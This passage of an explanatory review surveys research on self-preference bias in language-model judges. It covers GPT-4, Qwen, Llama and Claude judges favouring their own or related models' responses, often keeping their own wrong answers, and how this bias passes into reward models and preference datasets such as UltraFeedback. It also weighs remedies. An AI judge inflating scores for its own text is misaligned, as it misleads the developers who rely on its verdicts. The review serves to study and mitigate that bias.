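To test whether recognition causes preference, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries. After GPT-3.5 trained on 500 CNN articles, its recognition score on new CNN articles rose from 0.481 to 0.959, and its preference for its own summaries rose from 0.431 to 0.970. On XSUM, which it had not trained on, recognition rose to 0.764 and preference to 0.787. None of the training examples involved judging which summary was better, yet preference rose to nearly the same level as recognition.

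On average, the judges slightly preferred the summaries the models wrote before fine-tuning. This shows that fine-tuning had not improved the models' summaries, which would have justified their preference for their own.

As a control, Panickssery and colleagues also trained copies of the models on unrelated questions, such as which of two summaries was longer or had more vowels. Recognition and preference still moved together in these copies. After GPT-3.5 was trained on CNN articles to pick the longer summary, it gave its own CNN summaries a recognition score of 0.169 and a preference score of 0.188. The version trained to pick the summary with more vowels scored 0.176 and 0.171. The researchers take this as further support for a link between recognition and preference, but it also suggests a more ordinary explanation than one driving the other.

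All these prompts had much the same layout and allowed only "1" or "2" as an answer. A model trained to pick the longer summary may have kept picking it whatever the question was, and a model trained to pick its own summary may have picked it again when asked for the better one. If so, the experiment shows that training on one question affects answers to another, but explains little about why an ordinary judge prefers its own text. The researchers call their evidence initial and think that proof would require tools that did not yet exist for examining the inside of a model.

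The models were much worse at recognising their own summaries when they saw one summary at a time and had to say whether they had written it. GPT-4 nearly always said it hadn't written the summary, even when it had. Llama 2 gave summaries from every source about the same probability of being its own, between 0.715 and 0.730. This is mildly reassuring for training, because a judge that can't recognise its own text when it reads one response at a time can't score one of the policy's responses above another for being its own. But these models are several years old, and newer ones may be better at recognising their own text.

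### What a visible label does

The same researchers then added the source's name after each summary, sometimes correctly and sometimes with the two names swapped. With correct labels, GPT-4's preference for its own XSUM summaries was 0.73, close to its score without labels. With swapped labels it fell to 0.32, so GPT-4 mostly preferred the other summary when it was labelled as GPT-4's. GPT-3.5's preference for its own summaries fell from 0.61 to 0.46.

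On CNN, swapping the labels only lowered GPT-4's preference for its own highlights from 0.94 to 0.89. Its highlights may have differed so much from the alternatives in quality or style that the labels had little effect. Llama 2's preference hardly depended on whether the labels were right. On XSUM, correct and swapped labels both raised it from about 0.51 to over 0.8, which can't be explained by the model recognising its own text.

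Chae and colleagues found a similar effect in much newer models, which gave higher scores to selections of story elements labelled as their own. Some judges evidently favour a text because they have been told it is theirs. The label experiments don't show whether judges do the same after working out the authorship themselves.

### When a judge keeps its own wrong answer

News summaries have no answer key, so it is hard to tell in any single case whether a judge was right to prefer its own. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, instead used tasks with checkable answers: 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and short programming tasks (MBPP+). Eleven open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each judged their own answers against those of the same seven other models.

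Models that did well on a task were generally good at judging answers to it. The correlation between task accuracy and judging accuracy was between 0.71 and 0.90, depending on the task. Strong models also preferred their own answers more often than weak models did, as they should if their answers are better.

To separate merit from bias, the researchers looked at questions where exactly one of the two answers was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B, one of the strongest judges, chose its own answer, that answer was correct 97.3% of the time in mathematics, 84.1% on MMLU and 85.1% in programming. But when only the other model's answer was correct, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own 86.2% of the time in mathematics, 73.5% on MMLU and 62.7% in programming.

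These two sets of figures are compatible because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose that on 100 such questions, the judge has the correct answer 90 times and the other model has it 10 times. The judge chooses its own answer in 88 of the 90 cases where it is right and 8 of the 10 where it is wrong. About 92% of its votes for itself (88 of 96) are then justified, even though it chooses its own answer in 80% of the cases where it is wrong.

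Chen and colleagues found that stronger models tended to keep their wrong answers more often, although there were exceptions. In mathematics, Llama 3.3 70B kept its wrong answers 34.3% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B.

The results also depended heavily on which model wrote the competing answer. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B kept its wrong answer in every case where the correct answer came from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, but in only 20.7% of cases where it came from GPT-4o. A fixed preference for its own answers would have had the same effect in both comparisons, so most of the difference must come from something else, such as how convincing the correct answer looked.

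### Other models' wrong answers as a baseline

A judge that wrongly ranks 3.11 above 3.8 will probably choose an answer with the same error, whichever model wrote it. If the judge wrote that answer itself, the choice will look like favouritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* separates shared error from favouritism by repeating the comparison with the same correct answer, but with another model's wrong answer in place of the judge's own.

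Suppose that, over many questions, a judge gives its own wrong answers an average probability of 50% against the correct answers, and gives other models' wrong answers to the same questions 45%. Then 45 of the 50 points reflect the judge's difficulty with these questions, and only the remaining 5 can be a preference for its own text. Measuring against the answer key alone would count all 50 as self-preference.

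The researchers applied this baseline to four earlier experimental designs, including those of Chen and colleagues and Panickssery and colleagues, with 37,448 evaluation pairs in all. Only 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. In 44% of the experiments, the judge showed no extra preference for its own wrong answers or voted for them less often than for other models' wrong answers. A selection of the results shows how much judges differ:

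| Judge | Task | Probability given to its own wrong or inferior answer | Excess over the baseline (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 | 54.1% | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0% | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MATH500 | 21.4% | −3.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MMLU | 18.7% | −12.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Open-ended requests | 43.5% | 22.9 |
| GPT-4 | XSUM summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 |

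The paper reports that the baseline removes 89.6% of the measured bias on average. This average understates the remaining bias because it includes reductions of more than 100%, which occur whenever the excess is negative. In mathematics the average reduction was 98.76%, but Qwen2.5-72B kept 20 of its 54 points of bias. Llama 3.2 3B's negative excess raises the average reduction without making Qwen2.5-72B any less biased for a developer who uses it as a judge.

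The individual figures are uncertain too. The mathematics result for Qwen2.5-72B rests on only 20 examples, because the model made so few mistakes. The negative result for GPT-4 may partly reflect the choice of substitutes, which came from Llama 3.1 405B and other models newer than GPT-4. The researchers used a substitute only if GPT-5, their reference judge, had ranked it below the same competing summary, but the newer models' losing summaries may still have been better than GPT-4's.

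The paper addresses this problem by reporting that judges and the models that supplied their substitutes had similar win rates overall, with a correlation of 0.85. The conclusions also held when the researchers used only substitutes with the same wrong answer as the judge's, or only substitutes from models of about the same ability, though the estimates were less precise.

The part of the measured bias that the baseline subtracts is still a problem for training, even though it isn't favouritism. Suppose a policy answers a mathematics question twice, once correctly and once with an error that it often makes. If the judge is a copy of the policy, it may well accept the error and prefer the wrong response. Comparing two responses from one model doesn't prevent this, because the judge's mistake is about the content of one response, not about who wrote it. The two papers together suggest that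 many of the votes researchers have counted as self-enhancement bias are mistakes of this kind. If so, same-model comparisons remove less of the problem than the raw figures imply.

### Pairs of equal quality

Another approach is to compare only responses that are about equally good. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), which found a positive bias in 8 of 20 models and a negative one in 9, had 20 models answer 100 questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every response from 0 to 10, in steps of 0.25, for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The study counted two responses as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

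In one example, a user wanted an easy way to clean a showerhead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both suggested soaking it in a bag of vinegar, and their answers scored 9.25 and 9.375. The researchers measured how often each judge chose its own response in such pairs. They then subtracted a baseline measured on pairs without a response from that judge, to remove the effects of position and of a general preference for certain styles.

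Scoring all the responses with this method cost \$77.81, while the researchers estimate that human annotation would have cost \$5,000 to \$7,500. The method relies heavily on scores from GPT-5 and Gemini, which differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same response, about twice the largest gap that the method treats as equal quality. Random disagreements mostly add noise, but if both models underrate a judge's answers, that judge will look biased when it correctly prefers them. In a check on deliberately difficult cases, three human experts sorted 1,000 responses into groups of equal quality, and their groupings agreed with the method's on 79.8% of pairs.

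Capable judges were not reliably fairer in this study. Several of the leading models could easily tell good responses from bad ones, yet still favoured their own when both responses were equally good. This is consistent with the results for the larger Qwen models under the wrong-answer baseline.

### Favouring relatives

A judge may also favour models from the same developer, which often share training data and methods with it. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues at Amazon Web Services measured this in *Play Favorites* (2025), using nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families. Each model answered 596 requests, and three trained people rated every answer for qualities such as completeness, helpfulness and factual correctness. The nine models then acted as judges and rated the same answers.

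The researchers fitted a regression to the scores. In simplified form, it is

judge's score = the judge's general leniency + β × human score + γ if the judge wrote the answer + λ if a relative of the judge wrote it

Here β measures how closely the judge follows the human ratings, γ is the bonus for its own answers, and λ is the bonus for answers from the rest of its family. In the paper's illustration, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If people rate two answers 0.5 each and leniency is zero, the judge gives 0.65 to its own answer and 0.40 to one from a model outside its family. Because leniency has a separate term, a judge that scores every model generously doesn't appear biased toward its own answers.

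The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers a bonus. Two older Claude models gave theirs almost none, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, raised the scores of both older Claude models. Llama and Mistral judges showed no such family bias.

Most of these bonuses were small, but the judges' average scores were nearly all between 0.90 and 1. The gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was only about 0.02, roughly the size of the bonus, so even a slight bias could reverse the order of two leading models.

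The results changed little when Spiliopoulou and colleagues controlled for length, or replaced the human ratings with those of judges from other model families. But the regression can't distinguish a preference for authorship from a preference for style. If a judge likes a style more than people do, and its own family writes in that style, the regression will count the difference as γ or λ. The human ratings were also imperfect, particularly for conciseness and logical soundness, where raters' agreement was only slightly better than chance after adjusting for how often they gave high scores.

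In training, a judge from the same family as the policy may still favour the policy's text, even if the two are different models. If Claude judges two responses from one smaller Claude model, a fixed bonus for the family's text cancels because both responses receive it, but a preference for the family's style can still favour the response that shows more of that style.

### Removing the names, or disguising the text

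Any remedy that lowers a judge's preference for its own text is useful when comparing different models, but when both responses come from the same model, a remedy can help only if it changes which one the judge prefers.

The easiest remedy is to remove visible names, including any in the responses themselves. For GPT-4 on XSUM, this prevents the swing from 0.73 to 0.32 that a false label can cause. Removing names only addresses the effect of authorship labels. The text stays the same, and GPT-4 still gave its own unlabelled summaries 0.705.

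A more ambitious version disguises the writing so that the judge can't recognise it. Panickssery and colleagues recommended doing this routinely if self-enhancement bias turned out to be as widespread as position bias. Mahbub and Feng took up the idea in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025). According to *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, their paper tests whether paraphrasing the text or replacing words with synonyms removes the judge's preference for its own text by disturbing superficial clues to the author.

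Using other models' wrong answers as a baseline complicates this approach. The later paper used Mahbub and Feng's design, with questions about long reading passages, and found that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B chose their own wrong answers 33.5% and 30.0% of the time. They chose other models' wrong answers more often, by 7.6 and 6.5 points, so they had no excess preference for their own answers that a disguise could remove. A third judge, Llama 4 Scout, did favour its own wrong answers over other models' wrong answers, by 6.5 points.

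Disguising a text's author also makes the text less familiar to the judge, because replacing a model's usual words with less usual ones lowers the probability the judge assigns to the text. If the judge then scores the text lower, the cause could be reduced recognition or reduced familiarity. To separate the two, researchers would need to compare disguised texts that are equally familiar to the judge but that it recognises as its own at different rates.

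Rewording responses to hide their author adds a processing step for each response and can damage it. A synonym that is harmless in an essay can make a legal definition or a line of code wrong. Hiding the author has little benefit when both responses come from the same model, unless the judge recognises the author of only one of them.

### Rewriting both responses in one style

A developer could instead have a model rewrite both responses in the same plain style before the judge reads them. This targets the judge's preference for familiar text more directly, so it could help even when one model wrote both responses.

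In the earlier example of two equally good 100-token answers, the more familiar one won 62% of comparisons. If rewriting narrows the difference in their log-probabilities from 10 to 2, the more familiar answer's advantage falls from 0.5 points to 0.1, and it wins only about 52%. Rewriting can make both texts more familiar or less, as long as their log-probabilities end up close.

Rewriting only one response could make matters worse. Xu and colleagues found that the judges they tested were more generous to translations the judges had paraphrased themselves. If a judge paraphrased only the rival's response in a mixed-model comparison, it would therefore introduce a new advantage as it removed the old one.

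The main difficulty, as Zheng and colleagues recognised, is changing the style and nothing else. A rewriting model may correct a mistake in one response or add a mistake to the other, and training would then apply the judge's verdict on the rewritten texts to the original responses. Rewriting also hides real differences in clarity, so the policy would get no reward for explaining something well. That may be acceptable for mathematics, but it would defeat the purpose of training a model to write stories.

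Rewriting each response requires another model call, which has to generate text as long as the response. When the judge outputs only a letter, the rewriting could easily take more compute than the judging.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Other remedies try to make the judge more accurate. In the main experiments of Chen and colleagues, the judge gave its verdict as a single letter, without reasoning. When they let it reason step by step first, the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B favoured its own wrong answers to mathematics problems fell from 56.9% to 19.3%. For Qwen2.5-32B the rate fell from 71.0% to 56.2%, and a version of that model trained for long reasoning had a rate of 34.6%. The benefit was smaller on MMLU, where the rate for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 48.1% to 41.2%.

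Reasoning gives the judge a chance to find the error in its own answer, so it should help most on problems the judge can check by working through them. Reasoning doesn't hide which model wrote each text or make the two texts equally familiar to the judge.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* tested the same remedy, reasoning, against its baseline and found inconsistent results. Qwen2.5-7B favoured its own wrong answers to mathematics problems over other models' wrong answers by 9.4 points without reasoning and 18.9 points with it. For Qwen2.5-14B, the difference rose from −2.8 to 18.4 points. The tests with and without reasoning covered different numbers of examples, so part of the change may be chance. But a judge could also become more partial while rejecting more wrong answers overall, if reasoning helps it find other models' errors more than its own.

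When training compares responses from a single model, a lower rate of accepting wrong answers is the more useful result, because any bias that depends only on authorship cancels. But the judge has to write a chain of reasoning for every comparison, and usually two, because it should see each pair in both orders.

A developer can also use a stronger judge. Chen and colleagues recommend testing how well a model performs a task before trusting it to judge that task, and suggest sending each request to the judge that is best in its subject. A stronger judge makes fewer mistakes, so there are fewer wrong answers of its own that it could favour. The benefit is limited, however, because in their results some of the strongest judges were the most likely to stick with their own answers when those answers were wrong.

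### Separate verdicts, and a correction afterwards

The 2026 study of equal-quality pairs, *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested a remedy that only requires changing the prompt. The judge compares the responses on one dimension at a time instead of giving one overall verdict. The idea comes from psychology, where structured assessments can make people rely less on first impressions. The study reports that this reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. With a reduction of that size, a judge that chose its own response 10 percentage points too often would still choose it about 7 points too often.

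Judging each dimension separately may leave less room for the judge's overall preference for one text to decide the outcome, particularly on dimensions with something definite to check. But it doesn't conceal the author or change how familiar either text is, so familiar wording could still sway a verdict on clarity. It also requires longer prompts and answers, or a separate call for each dimension, and the developer has to decide how much each dimension should count towards the final verdict.

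In *Play Favorites*, the judges rated each dimension with its own prompt and explained their reasoning first, yet the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still favoured their own text. This suggests not expecting too much from these measures. The bias of these models was larger for logical correctness than for most other dimensions, even though correctness should leave the least room for taste.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues instead propose estimating the bonuses γ and λ from a sample with human ratings, then subtracting them from the judge's scores. This requires no change to the responses or the prompt, but people have to rate the sample, and the estimate may not hold for a new task. The correction could improve a ranking of different models, but in a same-model comparison it subtracts the same number from both scores, so it doesn't change the labels or what the policy learns.

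## Training data that compares responses from several models

Developers of open models often train on an existing preference dataset instead of sampling new responses from their own policy. Many of these datasets compare responses from different models, so any bonus the judge gives its own responses doesn't cancel when it wrote only one of the pair. The best-known example is UltraFeedback. In *Lecture 7* of the course that accompanies his textbook, Lambert credits it with starting the wide use of DPO.

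### GPT-4 as both author and judge

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, gathered 63,967 prompts from six public sources and built a pool of 17 models to answer them. The pool contained GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's Bard and 14 open models, including Vicuna, Falcon and three sizes of Llama 2. For each prompt, the researchers picked four models at random and had each write one response.

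GPT-4 then graded every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It read all four responses to a prompt together, along with a description of what each grade meant, and gave a reason for each grade. The researchers averaged each response's four grades and compared the averages to form 340,025 pairs.

GPT-4 therefore graded some of its own responses. If each model was equally likely to be drawn, GPT-4 wrote one of the responses to about 15,000 prompts and appears in 2 of every 17 possible pairs, or about 12%. Many later projects use a smaller version with one pair per prompt. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) describes how that version picks each pair: the chosen response is the one with the highest overall score, and the rejected one is picked at random from the other three. If GPT-4's response scored highest whenever it was included,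 it would be the chosen response in about 24% of those pairs.

Cui and colleagues used UltraFeedback to train a reward model, UltraRM, and a model that writes critiques, UltraCM. They also trained UltraRM on about 410,000 comparisons based on human preferences, and used it to train a chat model, UltraLM-13B, by reinforcement learning. Across four sets of human preferences, UltraRM's choices matched people's 71.0% of the time on average, compared with 66.8% for a version trained on UltraFeedback alone. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) name Zephyr, Tulu 3 and Olmo 2 among the open models whose developers trained on data of this kind.

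### GPT-4's grades for its own responses

Cui and colleagues report that the GPT models scored best on all four qualities. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, give the average grades for all 17 models, including these:

| Author of the response | Average grade from GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.50 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.48 |
| WizardLM-70B | 4.14 |
| Bard | 4.12 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 3.91 |
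| Llama 2 7B Chat | 3.39 |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 2.57 |

These averages don't measure self-enhancement bias, because GPT-4 may well have written the best responses. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, scored almost the same, which is evidence against a large bonus for GPT-4's text alone. But GPT-4 may also have favoured GPT-3.5's text because the two models are related, and both averages are so close to the maximum of 5 that the scale may have hidden part of the difference between them.

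Cui and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with those of three students on 400 pairs of responses, 100 from UltraFeedback and the rest from three test sets. The students could choose either response or call a tie, so guessing would give 33% agreement. GPT-4 agreed with each student 59.7% of the time on average, slightly more often than the students agreed with one another. These figures pool all the pairs, so they can't show whether GPT-4 disagreed with people more often when one of the responses was its own.

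A similar dataset for programming, *CodeUltraFeedback* (2024), used GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge. It gave the highest grades to GPT-4-Turbo, a stronger model from the same family, and the next highest to itself. WizardCoder-33B and DeepSeek-Coder-33B-Instruct scored lower, although the paper describes both as highly capable. The paper suggests that these two models had too little alignment training, but a bias toward GPT models would have produced the same ranking.

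### How a bonus for authorship becomes a reward for style

A reward model fitted to such data takes only the prompt and the response as input, with no label for which model wrote the response, so it can't learn to add 0.8 points to a response because GPT-4 wrote it. But it can learn to add points for features that are more common in GPT-4's responses than in other models', because those features help predict which response wins.

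An invented example shows how much of the bonus a single feature can account for. Suppose the judge opens 80% of its own answers with a one-line summary, and other models do so 20% of the time. Each pair compares one of the judge's answers with an equally good answer from another model, and the judge adds 0.8 to its own answer's score.

In 64 of every 100 pairs, only the judge's answer has a summary, and the answer with the summary scores 0.8 higher. In 4 pairs, only the other answer has one, and it scores 0.8 lower. In the remaining 32, both answers have a summary or neither does, so these pairs don't affect the estimate. A least-squares fit to the score differences gives the summary the average value from the other 68 pairs:

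(64 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.8) / 68 ≈ 0.71

The reward model now gives 0.71 points for a summary that adds nothing to quality. If the judge's answers have two such features, independent and equally distinctive, the fit gives each about 0.46 points. A response with both then scores 0.92 points more than a response with neither, which exceeds the judge's original bonus. A policy that exaggerates the judge's style can therefore get a higher reward than the judge's typical answer would.

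This can happen even if the policy wrote none of the training data. When the policy writes two answers during reinforcement learning, one with a summary and one without, the reward model scores the one with the summary 0.71 higher. This difference doesn't cancel, because only one answer has a summary. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the exact solution would raise the share of the policy's answers that include a summary from 20% to 99.7%.

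The effect is weaker in UltraFeedback because GPT-4 wrote a response in only about 12% of the pairs. Suppose that in the other 88%, the judge adds no bonus and both models use summaries 20% of the time. The least-squares value falls from 0.71 to about 0.16, and the policy uses summaries in 54% of its answers. If GPT-3.5 shared both the style and the bonus, the value would be about 0.27 and the policy would use summaries in 78% of its answers. Even a modest share of the judge's own text may therefore matter when the penalty is weak, though these numbers depend on the invented bonus and on a reward model with only one feature.

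To reduce this kind of error, Cui and colleagues included models of several sizes from the same series, so that one style of writing would come with both good and bad responses. This worked reasonably well for the open models, with average grades from 3.39 to 3.91 for Llama 2 Chat and from 3.44 to 4.14 for WizardLM. But the pool had no weak GPT model. Its two GPT models averaged 4.50 and 4.48, so a reward model could still learn to give the style itself a high score. Some of the style may deserve it, for instance if GPT-4's answers are better organised, but the grades alone don't show how much is merit and how much is favouritism.

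### Small judges that learn GPT-4's preference

In *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can pick up a preference for another model's text in this way. Developers often train a small open model to imitate the verdicts of a large commercial one, because the small judge is cheaper to run. Liu and colleagues call the large model the teacher, and define teacher preference bias as a small judge's tendency to favour the teacher's responses more than their quality warrants.

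They trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on GPT-4's verdicts and written explanations for pairs of responses, some of which GPT-4 had written. They also had GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B judge the same pairs and trained further copies of Mistral on those verdicts. Two more copies learned from a mixture of GPT-4's data and one other model's. The researchers gave the trained judges two tests. The first used pairs from MT-Bench in which GPT-4 had written one response, and it recorded how often each judge chose GPT-4's. In the second, GPT-4 had written bad responses on purpose, for example by going off topic or including errors, and other models had written better ones:

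| Judge | Chose GPT-4's response on MT-Bench | Chose the better response over GPT-4's bad one |
|---|---|---|
| People | 62.8% | not applicable |
| Mistral, GPT-3.5's verdicts | 66.5% | 26.9% |
| Mistral, Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts | 67.6% | 36.0% |
| Mistral, GPT-4's verdicts | 75.3% | 18.2% |
| Mistral, GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's verdicts | 71.5% | 19.4% |
| Mistral, GPT-4's and Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts | 72.6% | 33.5% |

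The most informative comparison is between the GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 versions, which started from the same model and were given the same pairs. They were almost equally accurate on a wider sample of MT-Bench comparisons (70.0% and 69.5%), but the version that learned from GPT-4 chose GPT-4's responses about nine percentage points more often.

The second test is harder to interpret because Mistral chose correctly only 32.2% of the time even before it was trained on GPT-4's verdicts. GPT-4's bad responses evidently misled it without that training, though the training lowered its accuracy further.

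The researchers then kept only the pairs on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had given the same verdict. With one of their two training sets, the small judge still chose GPT-4's responses about 75% of the time, while with the other the rate fell from about 75% to 68.6%. Much of the preference must have come from GPT-4's explanations, or from verdicts on which both GPT models made the same mistake. In one training example, GPT-4 praised relevance and accuracy in its explanation, but also citations and depth of reasoning, which are typical of its own writing.

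A reward model fitted only to labels is not trained on the explanations, so it may inherit less of the bias than these small judges did. Liu and colleagues' experiment supports the first step of the argument, that training on a judge's verdicts can pass on its preference for its own text. They did not train a policy with their judges, so the experiment does not show how far a policy would move towards that text.

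### Thirty authors and one judge

The newer dataset from Melikidze and colleagues draws on a larger pool of 30 open models, from 12 families and with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. The researchers applied their method to four collections of prompts, the largest with 272,000. All 30 models answer each prompt, and an algorithm picks two of the responses. A single large language model grades the two separately from 1 to 5 on the same four qualities as in UltraFeedback, and the response with the higher average is labeled as preferred. The researchers chose this grading procedure after testing several judges and ways of grading.

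Grading each response separately prevents the judge from comparing its own text directly with another model's, but it doesn't guarantee fairness. Panickssery and colleagues found signs that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured their own summaries even when they scored one text at a time. The large pool doesn't guarantee fairness either, because a judge from one of the 12 families may favour that family's responses. A judge from outside the pool would have no text of its own to favour.

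The algorithm that picks the pairs affects how much damage a bonus can do. As labels come in, a reward model learns to predict the grade of each response and how uncertain that prediction is. The researchers' two preferred methods use these predictions to pick pairs likely to differ widely in quality. One of them, DeltaUCB, chooses the pair with the widest gap between the most optimistic estimate for one response and the most pessimistic estimate for the other.

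The judge's bias is less likely to change the label when one response is much better than the other. If the better response leads by 3 points and the judge adds 0.8 to the weaker one, the better response's chance of winning falls only from 95% to 90%. In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.5, it fell from 62% to 43%. But even when the gap is wide, a reward model can still learn to credit the style of the judge's family if that family mostly supplies the stronger response. The algorithm might then pick that family's responses as the strong half of a pair even more often, because it relies on a reward model trained on the same judge's labels.

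### Several judges

A developer can reduce the effect of one judge favouring its own text by averaging scores from several judges. Suppose four judges score both responses in a pair, and one of them wrote the weaker response and adds 0.8 to its score. Averaging reduces this bonus to 0.2. If the better response leads by 0.5 without the bonus, it wins 57% of the time, compared with 43% if the biased judge scores alone.

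The average improves further if the developer leaves out the scores of any judge that wrote one of the responses. The other three judges can't favour their own response, though they may still favour one from a related model. The developer has to drop the judge's scores for both responses, because otherwise the two averages would come from different sets of judges, and some judges give higher scores than others. Each extra judge also adds compute, because it has to read every response.

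Averaging helps much less when the judges are related. If two of the other three judges belong to the author's model family and each add 0.4, the average bonus is 0.4 instead of 0.2. If all four are versions of one model and each add 0.8, the average bonus is still 0.8. This is a practical concern because Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that GPT and Claude judges favoured other models in their families. Averaging also doesn't remove a preference that all the judges share, such as one for model-written text over human text, even if the judges come from different developers.

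Each judge also needs to score both responses. If the responses go to different judges, and one adds 0.8 points while the other adds nothing, the comparison is off by 0.8, even when the same policy wrote both. Assigning the judges at random does limited harm, because the extra points help the better response as often as the worse one. A response with a lead of 0.5 would still win about 61% of the time, compared with 62% without the error. The harm becomes systematic if each model grades its own responses, because each response then gets the bonus its author gives itself, and the model that favours itself most gains the most.

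It is cheaper to have different judges label different pairs and train on all the labels together. The mixed versions in Liu and colleagues' experiment come close to this. On MT-Bench, combining GPT-4's judgments with another model's reduced the rate of choosing GPT-4's responses to 71.5% or 72.6%, roughly halfway between the results for the two judges alone.

On the deliberately bad responses, adding GPT-3.5's verdicts to GPT-4's raised the rate of correct choices only from 18.2% to 19.4%, while adding Qwen's raised it to 33.5%. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from the same developer, so the result fits the concern about related judges. But Qwen's verdicts also produced a better result than GPT-3.5's when each was used alone, and the comparison involves only one small judge model and two mixtures.

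Liu and colleagues' own remedy uses the second judge more selectively. They train an extra model on the pairs where both judges agree, and use it to discard labels that look doubtful. The second judge then lists serious flaws in each response and rewrites GPT-4's explanation to account for them. With GPT-3.5 as the second judge, the resulting model chose GPT-4's responses 68.7% of the time and was correct on 39.1% of the deliberately bad ones. It chose GPT-3.5's responses 66.1% of the time, compared with 68.0% for people, so it did not start to favour GPT-3.5 instead. Filtering the labels without rewriting the explanations raised accuracy on the deliberately bad responses only to 27.4%, and a developer who trains an ordinary reward model could use only the filtering.

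### Responses from many models or from the policy alone

Given these risks, one might ask why developers compare different models' responses at all. Variety is one reason, particularly for reward models. Melikidze and colleagues tested several ways of choosing pairs for the same UltraFeedback prompts. They used each resulting dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model:

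| How the pairs were chosen | Policy's average gain on four benchmarks | Reward model's gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original UltraFeedback pairs | 3.7 points | 29.5 points |
| Two of the 30 models at random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Best and worst of the 30 responses, according to the judge | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| DeltaUCB | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3 32B always preferred to Qwen3 0.6B | 13.7 | 10.0 |

The last method uses no judge and assumes that the larger of two Qwen models always writes the better response. This removes the judge's authorship bonus, but it makes the labels depend entirely on which model wrote each response. The developers of the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 used this approach. It gave the largest gain for the policy, much of it from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2. But it produced by far the worst reward model, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety. If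 every winning response comes from one model and every losing response from another, a reward model can do well in training by only learning to tell the two models apart.

Another reason to mix models is that a policy can learn from stronger responses than it could yet write itself. The evidence that this matters is mixed. Ivison and colleagues made three sets of 10,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, using only responses from its highest-scoring, middle or lowest-scoring models. The same 13-billion-parameter policy averaged 56.8 on a range of tests before training, and 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5 respectively after training on each set. The researchers conclude that GPT-4's choices between responses mattered more than the strength of the models that wrote them. This makes the quality of the judge more important, and suggests that a developer who leaves out the strongest models may lose little performance.

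One reason for using the policy's own responses is how reward models work. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert explains that models have different writing patterns, so preferences between responses from the policy or closely related models are more reliable for training the policy. He adds that the need for such data is not well documented.

*More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from safety training. The researchers trained six open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO, using the same 10,000 prompts but different sources for the responses. In one version, the policy wrote several responses and a reward model picked the best and worst. In others, the preferred response always came from GPT-4o or a larger open model, and the rejected one came from the policy. In the rest, the reward model picked from the pooled responses of up to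 11 models. The researchers then tried to provoke harmful answers with 100 adversarial prompts.

The policies trained on their own responses gave the fewest harmful answers. Those trained on pairs from the pool did worse, and those trained to prefer a stronger model's responses did worst. When the stronger model was GPT-4o, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a simple classifier could easily tell the chosen responses from the rejected ones. Wang and colleagues infer that the policy was learning GPT-4o's surface style instead of how to recognise a harmful request. No judge chose the winners in that version, so the failure isn't self-enhancement bias, but it shows that a policy may readily learn from the author's style when authorship predicts the label.

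All the versions scored about the same on five general benchmarks. This is only weak evidence that the source of the responses doesn't matter for ordinary use, because these benchmarks mostly test knowledge and common sense. Cui and colleagues also saw a gain of only about one point on similar tests after reinforcement learning.

Researchers comparing the two sources of data need to use the same judge for both, or they may mistake the effect of changing the judge for the effect of changing which models wrote the responses. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* avoids this by using PairRM, a separate model for comparing responses, to label both the policy's own pairs and the UltraFeedback pairs. Replacing GPT-4's labels also removes any bonus that GPT-4 gave its own responses, although a model built for judging can still inherit preferences from its training data.

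A developer can keep much of the variety without pairing responses from different models. Many models could each write several responses to a prompt, and the judge could compare only responses from the same model. Any bonus the judge gives for authorship would then cancel in every pair, while the reward model would still be trained on many styles. However, the quality gaps within pairs would usually be smaller than those between a strong model and a weak one, and Melikidze and colleagues' results suggest that wide gaps help.

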